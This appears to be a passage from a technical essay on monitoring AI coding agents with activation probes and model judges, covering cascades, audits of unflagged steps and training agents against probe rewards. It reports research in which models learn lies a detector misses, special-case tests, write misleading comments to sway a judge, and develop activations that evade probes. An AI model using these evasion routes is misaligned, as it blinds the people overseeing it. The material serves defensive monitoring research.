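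The cascade that McKenzie and colleagues built for high-stakes conversations works in four steps:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The system ranks the scores and selects the k% of conversations nearest the median. With k = 20, these run from the 40th to the 60th percentile.
3. The judge scores the selected conversations.
4. Each of those gets the average of the two scores as its final score, while all others keep the probe's score.

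The median score is a proxy for the point at which the probe is least certain. These probes tended to underestimate the stakes, so their mistakes did not peak at 0.5, the obvious choice. A live system can estimate the median from its latest scores without any labels.

With several judges, the cascade matched the AUROC of the judge alone using a half to a third of the computation. For example, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well reading only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about as it did reading all of them. With the strongest judge, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade used much less computation and came close to the judge's best result alone, but did not exceed it.

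The reason the combination helps is clearer when the judge is weak. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B was less accurate than the probe, yet the two together beat either one, which can only happen if they make different mistakes. For example, the word "fatal" in a build log might mislead only the probe, while a comment such as "legacy format" might mislead only the judge.

Averaging the probe's and judge's scores helps more when their errors overlap less. If each has an AUROC of 0.91, again with bell-shaped scores of equal width, the average has an AUROC of 0.97 when their errors are unrelated, 0.94 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.91 when they are identical. Averaging can hurt performance when one score is much worse than the other or is on a different scale. For example, adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the result much worse than the probe alone.

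An agent's own account of its actions can also mislead the judge. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, reports a finding by METR about an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Hiding the reasoning does not always help, since removing it made the judge worse in *Terminal Wrench*. Because a judge that reads a persuasive justification may clear steps that a probe was right to flag, a developer could send steps with very high probe scores to a person even when the judge clears them.

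### Most suspicious or most uncertain

McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the judge the conversations with the highest or the lowest scores, and letting the judge's score replace the probe's. Sending the conversations with scores around the median, and averaging the two scores, gave the most consistent results. But all their test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two classes. They write that they would not recommend this routing for deployment.

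When bad steps are rare, sending the judge the steps with scores nearest the median would miss nearly all of them. In the million-step example, the median score belongs to an ordinary harmless step, and the 50,000 steps nearest to it would include, on average, fewer than one of the 1,000 bad steps. The 50,000 steps with the highest scores would include about 900, so a monitor meant to find rare bad steps should send those.

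A developer can adapt the uncertainty rule to rare events by measuring uncertainty from the decision threshold instead of the median. The monitor then has two thresholds. It immediately blocks steps that score above the upper one, passes those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the judge. With the thresholds set at FPRs of 0.1% and 5%, this would save only 1,434 of 50,850 judge calls, and the monitor would block 999 harmless steps without the judge reviewing them. This is worthwhile only if the agent can do serious damage in the seconds before a judge answers.

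The probe's uncertainty is a better basis for choosing which cases to send to the judge when both classes are common and every case needs a correct label, such as when a developer sorts finished runs into successes and failures. It is also useful for choosing which steps people should label next, because labeling a step that the probe already classifies with confidence improves the probe little.

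### Calling a critic when the agent is unsure

In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) use a different signal because they want to improve the agent's choices rather than catch misconduct. Their critic is a second call to a language model that reads the situation, the agent's reasoning and the list of permitted actions, then recommends an action. The agent consults the critic only at some steps.

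The system uses the agent's uncertainty about what to do to decide when to call the critic. It measures this uncertainty without a probe, from the probabilities that the agent assigns to the permitted actions. It computes the entropy of these probabilities and divides it by the maximum possible entropy to get a value between 0 and 1. It then adds 1 if the two most likely actions are nearly tied, and calls the critic if the sum exceeds a threshold.

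Suppose there are four permitted actions, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The normalised entropy is 0.80, and the near-tie between the top two adds 1, so the sum is 1.80. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.31 and there is no tie, so the sum is 0.31. With a threshold of 1, the critic would be called only in the first case. The near-tie matters because, if one of the top two actions is right and the probabilities can be trusted, an agent that picks the more probable one is wrong 0.40 / 0.85 = 47% of the time.

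In ALFWorld, the game that Wilhelm and Kao also used, the full system raised the success rate from 24.6% to 78.3% while using about as many tokens as an agent without a critic. The system also fine-tuned the agent on its successful runs as it went along, so the gain did not come from selective calls alone. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter agent with a 3-billion-parameter critic matched a 14-billion-parameter agent without one.

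The signal has two limitations for safety monitoring. It requires a list of permitted actions, which exists in a game but not for a coding agent that writes its own commands. It can also show little uncertainty at a bad step. For example, by the time the agent writes the special case for "04/03/25", it may show no uncertainty about its next action. Consistent with this, Wilhelm and Kao found that a related measure of uncertainty only weakly predicted bad actions.

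Park and colleagues also derive when a call is worth its price, and this part carries over to a judge. Let c be the cost of the call, ρ the chance that it corrects an error, and γ the gain from a correction. The call pays if

P(error) > c / (ρ·γ).

Suppose a judge call costs 5 cents, the judge catches 80% of bad steps, and catching one prevents $50 of damage. A call is then worth its cost for any step with more than a 0.125% chance of being bad. In the table above, steps between the 1% and 5% thresholds have a 0.43% chance on average, so they are worth judging. Steps between the 5% and 20% thresholds have a 0.05% chance, so they are not. If a bad step does $1,000 of damage, the break-even chance drops to 0.006% and the second group is worth judging too.

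### Interventions that spoil good runs

The calculation so far assumes that a false alarm only wastes the judge's time. If the monitor interrupts the agent, a false alarm can also ruin the agent's work. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* summarises work by Vasudev and colleagues, who found that a critic could predict failure well on recorded runs and still lower the success rate once it intervened, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

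A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a critic flags 60% of the runs that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed. Its advice turns 10% of the flagged failures into successes and 30% of the flagged successes into failures. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the advice adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.8 percentage points to the success rate and subtracts 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 4.2, leaving it at 67.6%. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the same critic adds 4.8 points and subtracts 1.2. A critic that helped an earlier agent may therefore lower the success rate of a better one, even if the critic's accuracy hasn't changed.

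AUROC on recorded runs doesn't measure how interventions affect the agent's success rate, because nothing in a recording responds to the alarm. To measure that, the developer has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without interventions and compare the success rates. Until then, the response to a probe's alarm should be mild. Having a judge read the step while the agent waits takes a few seconds and leaves the run intact. If the judge takes three seconds and the probe flags 5% of steps, the average delay is 0.15 seconds per step. The monitor can reserve halting for alarms that the judge confirms.

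### Layers in practice

Large AI companies now use this arrangement. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible despite false alarms, but sends its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal coding-agent traffic, some of its most sensitive work, straight to the reviewer.

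Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Kramár and colleagues) have each published a similar cascade for detecting misuse by users. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic's probes, unlike Google DeepMind's, read all layers and cover both the request and the answer. Neither design addresses an agent that misbehaves without being asked to.

### Auditing the steps that nobody flagged

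In a cascade, the judge never reads the steps that the probe passes, so nobody learns what the probe misses. Sending the judge a random sample of the passed steps would reveal some of these misses. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does this with 5% of the activity its probes let through.

In the million-step example, the probe passes 949,150 steps, 100 of them bad. Auditing 5% of the passed steps adds about 47,500 judge calls, which lowers the saving in calls from 95% to 90%. The audit finds about five of the bad steps, assuming the judge recognises them. Dividing by the sampling rate gives an estimate of 5 / 0.05 = 100 misses, but because the audit finds so few, the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 230. The corresponding range for the probe's TPR is 80% to 97%.

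People need to check the misses the audit reports, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps will report about 475 of them along with the five real misses. Without that check, the developer would estimate about 9,600 misses instead of 100.

At a much lower audit rate of 0.2%, the chance of finding none of the 100 missed steps is 82%. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed part of its internal traffic only by sampling at that rate, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part.

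Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more missed steps per call. Suppose the developer audits 20% of the steps between the 5% and 20% thresholds and 2% of the steps below both. This takes slightly fewer calls than a uniform 5% audit but finds about 17 missed steps instead of five, and the extra examples are useful for retraining. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer counts each find in the upper group as five misses and each find in the lower group as 50. The standard error of the estimate falls only modestly, from about 44 misses to 35. The developer should still audit the lower group, because a probe that can't detect a whole kind of cheating will give low scores to steps that involve it.

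Auditing whole runs is cheaper than auditing scattered steps. With caching, judging all 50 steps of one run costs the equivalent of 172,500 tokens, while judging one random step in each of 50 runs costs about 1.3 million. The developer learns more from the scattered steps, since steps from the same run tend to share errors, but probably not seven times as much.

Audits are also the most direct way to notice that the probe has become worse at catching bad steps. Tracking the share of steps that the probe flags requires no extra work, and a sudden change in it suggests that the agent or its tasks have changed. But this share barely changes when the probe misses more bad steps, because almost all flagged steps are harmless. If the TPR fell from 90% to 50%, the number of flags per million steps would drop from 50,850 to 50,450, too little to notice. The number of misses found by a 5% audit would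 rise from about five to about 25.

The audit sample has to come from a full record of what the agent did, because the monitor's own log contains only the steps the probe scored and can't reveal any it skipped. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring and found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026.

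## Using the probe's score to train the agent

Using a probe to flag or halt steps does not change the agent's weights. If the probe begins to miss bad steps, the cause is chance, a new kind of task, or an update made for other reasons. When the probe's score is used as a reward, training changes the weights after every batch of runs in whatever way raises the score, so the agent can learn to exploit the probe's mistakes.

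Developers still have reason to want such a reward, because training can take hundreds of thousands of runs and judging every step is expensive. A second reason is that a judge rewards what looks good. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues that a model trained only on its outputs may learn to give the right-looking answer without adopting the intended behaviour, and that a reward based on activations could make this harder.

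### Two ways to raise a reward

Suppose the reward for a step is 1 minus a probe's cheating score. In the `parse_date` run, the reward for step 4 rises if the agent handles two-digit years properly instead of writing the special case. It also rises if the agent writes the same special case but its activations are less far along the probe's "cheat" direction. Because the reward depends only on the score, training reinforces both changes equally.

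The second change is possible because the probe measures one direction out of thousands, and different activations can lead to the same text. The three-number probe from the first section gave the activation (1.2, 0.4, −1.0) a score of 0.59. If the first number is 0.7 instead, the score is 0.49. If the later layers still produce the same command, the step is as bad as before, but its score is now below a threshold of 0.5. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) summarises research finding that models can develop obfuscated representations, which are activations in which the probe no longer detects a property that the behaviour still has.

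A judge that reads only text doesn't have this problem. The same text gets the same score, apart from randomness in the judge, so the agent must change what it writes to get a higher score. The new text may still be misleading. A comment such as "legacy format" can raise the judge's score for step 4 without improving the code. But the comment stays in the log, where a person or a stronger judge can find it later, while a change in activations doesn't alter the log.

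The risk also depends on how the score enters training. If the score is part of the loss, the training algorithm calculates how each weight should change to lower the probe's score, so it acts on the activations directly. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives only a numerical reward for each attempt and makes high-reward attempts more likely. A third option is to use the probe's score to pick the better of two finished responses, then train on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use the probe itself.

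Wehner and Fritz compared the first and third options on Gemma-3-1B, using toxicity as the property to remove. For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and the probe picked the least and most toxic replies as a training pair. Training lowered the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14%, and a new probe trained afterwards still had an AUROC of 0.926. When an ordinary text classifier picked the pairs instead of the probe, the share fell to 11%, but training damaged detection more, and a new probe reached an AUROC of only 0.770.

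The result was weaker when the probe's score was added to the loss as a penalty. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958 with the penalty and 0.974 without it. Wehner and Fritz suspect that putting the probe directly in the loss makes it easier for the model to evade. They ran each condition once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so these results are tentative.

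### Probes that go stale

Training also changes activations when no reward depends on the probe, so a probe whose weights stay fixed becomes less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models and retested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of model update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. After light fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven ended below 0.70.

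AUROC understates the problem for a monitor with a strict threshold. The harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC across all updates, but the share of harmful prompts they detected at an FPR of 1% fell by ten percentage points. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes for private information, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

A stale probe is a milder problem than an obfuscated representation because the information is usually still in the activations. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and in all 111 this method either brought AUROC back above 0.70 or recovered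 at least half of the loss. Duan tried it only on ordinary updates, not on models trained on a probe's score.

Some probe designs lose less performance when the model is updated. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals. Probes that compared each activation with those of fixed reference examples lost fewer than 5 points on average.

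Agents are usually updated by reinforcement learning, and the evidence on whether probes keep working afterward is mixed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A fixed probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined reinforcement-learning checkpoints whose activations were almost identical to the base model's (cosine similarities of at least 0.9998). Xu and colleagues compared two models that different developers had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. The positions of the numbers most useful for predicting value overlapped more than expected by chance, but this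 doesn't show that one model's probe would work on the other.

The probe may therefore raise fewer alarms during training for at least three reasons: the agent behaves better, the probe has become outdated, or the agent's representations have become obfuscated. The probe's scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### A reward probe on a frozen model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, avoided rewarding changes in the trained model's activations by having the reward probes read a frozen copy of the starting model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. The task was to reduce false claims in long factual answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. The training worked as follows:

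1. One probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the software asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. The frozen model reads the response, and a probe on its activations estimates whether the response resolves the error. There is one such probe for retractions and another for corrections. Both learned from grades by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
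4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the frozen model's own ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model, for 360 training steps in total.

The trained system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate once the corrections were inserted. The system also generated 32 responses to each suspected error and used the probes to choose one. Without any training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims when given the same monitor and inserted corrections, so much of the gain came from the monitor rather than the reward.

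Several checks suggest that the improvement was real. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not become vague. Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time in 1,000 blind comparisons. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. However, Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so any systematic mistake in its grading could count as a gain. Prasad and colleagues checked some labels by hand to limit this risk.

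They also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. When the reward probes chose the best of 32 responses, the share of errors resolved was essentially the same whether the probes used the trained model's activations or the frozen model's. A developer could therefore keep only the trained model after training. This result comes from a single training run in which the reward never depended on the trained model's activations, so it doesn't show how well the probes would work if the reward had depended on them.

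The frozen copy removes most of a probe's usual compute advantage, because the copy has to process the whole run again instead of reusing the agent's activations. For the 50-step run and 70-billion-parameter agent in the compute estimates, this second pass takes almost nine times as many operations as an 8-billion-parameter judge with caching.

The extra computation is proportionally smaller during training. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so running a model over the text once more adds roughly a quarter to the total. Many training methods already run the starting model on every attempt to measure how far the agent has drifted from it. If the probe uses that model's activations, it adds almost no computation. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their rewards cost $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, compared with $344,064 for Gemini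 2.5 Pro with web search. Most of that saving comes from replacing a large judge that searches the web, so a developer with a cheap judge should expect to save much less.

### When training with a lie detector led to honesty

When the probe reads a frozen model, the agent can still evade it in one way, by writing text that the frozen model represents as harmless. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a linear probe that read the activations of the original model rather than those of the model in training.

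The dataset contained about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the assistant's context includes a log of unsuitable content shown to children. The detector was trained on 5% of the data. For the rest, a fixed rule scored the answers to simulate labellers who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector flags the lie. The rule gave 1 to an honest answer, −1 to a detected lie and 2 to an undetected lie.

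If a model lied without regard to the detector, a lie would earn an average of

2(1 − TPR) − TPR = 2 − 3·TPR,

which is more than the honest reward of 1 only if the TPR is below one third. But with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers and learns from their scores, lying took over at a much higher TPR. Below about 70% to 75%, more than 85% of answers were deceptive. The models must have learned which lies the detector tended to miss.

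Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** With GRPO, a model trained with a detector that had a TPR of 95% lied in 8% of its answers. With a TPR of 57%, another lied in 93%.
- **Less exploration.** DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't try out lies and see which ones score well. At realistic TPRs, it produced fewer than 25% deceptive answers.
- **A strong penalty for drift.** GRPO maximised R − β·KL, where R is the reward and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of an honest starting model. At a TPR of about 68%, a large β brought lying close to zero, while a β below 0.05 gave about 90% undetected lies. At a TPR of 91%, β mattered much less.

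*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) and work by Cundy and Gleave for the same broad conclusion, that the outcome depends on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the limits on drift.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90%, more than twice the TPR that McKenzie and colleagues' best probe reached at an FPR of 1%. But a developer can accept more false alarms in training than in deployment, because a false alarm in training lowers the reward for one good step instead of halting someone's work. Allowing an FPR of 1% instead of 0.1% raised the TPR of Cundy and Gleave's detector from about 68% to 91%.

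The incentives may explain why the models of Prasad and colleagues improved while many of Cundy and Gleave's learned to lie. Prasad and colleagues gave no separate reward for making a false claim, whereas Cundy and Gleave gave double the reward for an undetected lie. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests is closer to the second case. If passing earns a reward of 1, the agent has a 30% chance of passing honestly, a cheat always passes, and the developer subtracts a penalty c whenever the probe flags the cheat, then cheating has the lower expected reward only when c·TPR exceeds 0.7. A TPR of 90% therefore requires a penalty of at least 0.78. But if the agent finds a kind of cheat that the probe never flags, increasing the penalty won't deter it.

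A drift limit holds back useful changes along with harmful ones, and it helps only if the starting model already behaves well. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of frontier models could use a strong limit, since recent training methods for reasoning models use ever smaller values of β. The limit also applies to word probabilities rather than activations, so it can't guarantee that a probe on the agent itself stays valid.

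### Refitting the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* took the riskier approach of including the score from a probe on the trained model's own activations directly in the loss. Its harmfulness experiments used two models that readily answered dangerous requests. With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero, but the answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together, so the fixed threshold no longer separated them. A drift limit applied throughout didn't prevent this.

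When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, the models became much less harmful but rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", and others produced broken text. The probe only detects what the agent should avoid, so its score can reward any step that doesn't look bad, including a useless one.

The honesty results were cleaner. On 100 prompts that pressed Qwen3-14B to contradict its own beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after training with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of probes. Its answers stayed coherent, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same. The researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint, so the honesty scores are probably somewhat too high.

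New linear probes trained on the finished models worked nearly as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness. The dishonesty figures come from the same kind of data the probes were trained on. On the prompts used to measure the gain in honesty, a new probe reached only 0.69 to 0.72, but the score on the original model was also low, at 0.73.

Refitting can take a lot of compute. In the harmfulness experiments, the current model had to process 1,500 labelled answers after each update, while the update used only 16 new answers. Larger batches or less frequent refits would reduce the compute used for refitting relative to training. The labelled answers stayed the same, so refitting corrected for shifted activations but gave the probe no examples of new kinds of bad behaviour. If an agent keeps finding new ways to pass tests, the developer would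 also need a judge or people to label recent steps.

A new probe can't recover information that training has removed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an objective that pushed a model's activations towards what a probe could reconstruct. This objective erased other information from the activations, and newly trained probes lost accuracy too. The runs against harmfulness and honesty probes lasted only 50 and 30 updates, respectively, so longer training might still cause a similar loss.

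### Evidence kept out of the reward

The main argument against all such training is that the developer may lose a monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026) replies in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* that not researching the method would be a clear mistake, though he isn't sure that using it on frontier models would turn out well. He expects no immediate risk or benefit, because the method would be very awkward to fit into the software that trains those models.

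A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some evidence out of the reward, such as a held-out probe that is trained on separate labels and never used to score training runs. Wehner and Fritz trained two held-out probes, which had an AUROC of 0.938 after DPO with a single reward probe. A held-out probe needs a few hundred more labels, 500 in their case, and almost no computation. But if it reads the same layer as the reward probe and was trained on similar examples, it may fail too. It also stops being independent once the developer uses it to decide which version of the agent to keep.

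A judge that audits a random sample of agent runs during training gives a different kind of evidence from the probe, because it doesn't depend on activations. For training with 1,000 updates and 256 agent runs per update, judging every run would cost about $151,000 at the $0.59 per run estimated earlier for a judge with caching. Judging 1% would cost about $1,500 and cover 2,560 runs, enough to compare the rate of cheating early and late in training unless cheating is very rare.

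Together, the three signals help to separate better behaviour from a failing probe:

| Reward probe's alarms | Held-out probe's alarms | Cheats the judge finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Fall | The agent cheats less |
| Fall | No change | No change | The reward probe no longer detects the cheating |
| Fall | Fall | No change | Both probes miss it, and need new labels or a different design |
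| Fall | No change | Fall | The held-out probe is stale, or the agent's text misleads the judge |

In the last case, people need to read some of the steps that only the held-out probe flags. Even when all three signals fall, the agent may have found a cheat that both probes and the judge miss, so people should read a few unflagged steps too.

### Approval given step by step

MONA credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which removes one way of manipulating a probe or a judge. Suppose the agent adds a comment in step 2 saying that some callers send dates in a legacy format, so that the special case in step 4 looks more reasonable and receives higher approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the agent to influence the overseer this way, but MONA gives step 2 no credit for the later gain.

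This limit on the horizon doesn't protect the probe itself. If the probe computes the approval for step 4 from the agent's activations at that step, changing those activations can raise the reward without any preparation in earlier steps. The same weights produce the activations at every step, so an update that raises the score at one step can change the scores at all the others. Step-by-step approval may even increase the training pressure to evade the probe, because a 50-step run gives the agent 50 scores to learn from instead of one. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that frequent feedback on a model's own attempts makes evasion likely.

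An approval probe therefore needs the same safeguards as any other reward probe, and reading its activations from a frozen copy of the model works well. After a run ends, the copy can process the whole text once and produce an activation at the end of every step. The score for step 4 still can't reflect whether the tests passed in step 5, because each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. The probe also has to distinguish good steps from bad ones within a task, since a score that reflects only the task cancels out in training.

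The frozen copy keeps the probe's weights matched to the activations it reads, but the agent's behaviour still changes. After several hundred updates, the agent may take steps unlike any in the probe's training data, and a high score for such a step is weak evidence that the overseer would approve. The developer can regularly have the overseer score a sample of recent steps, and pause training when those scores begin to diverge from the probe's. So far, the published tests of probe-based rewards cover single answers and short corrections, not agents that work through dozens of steps.
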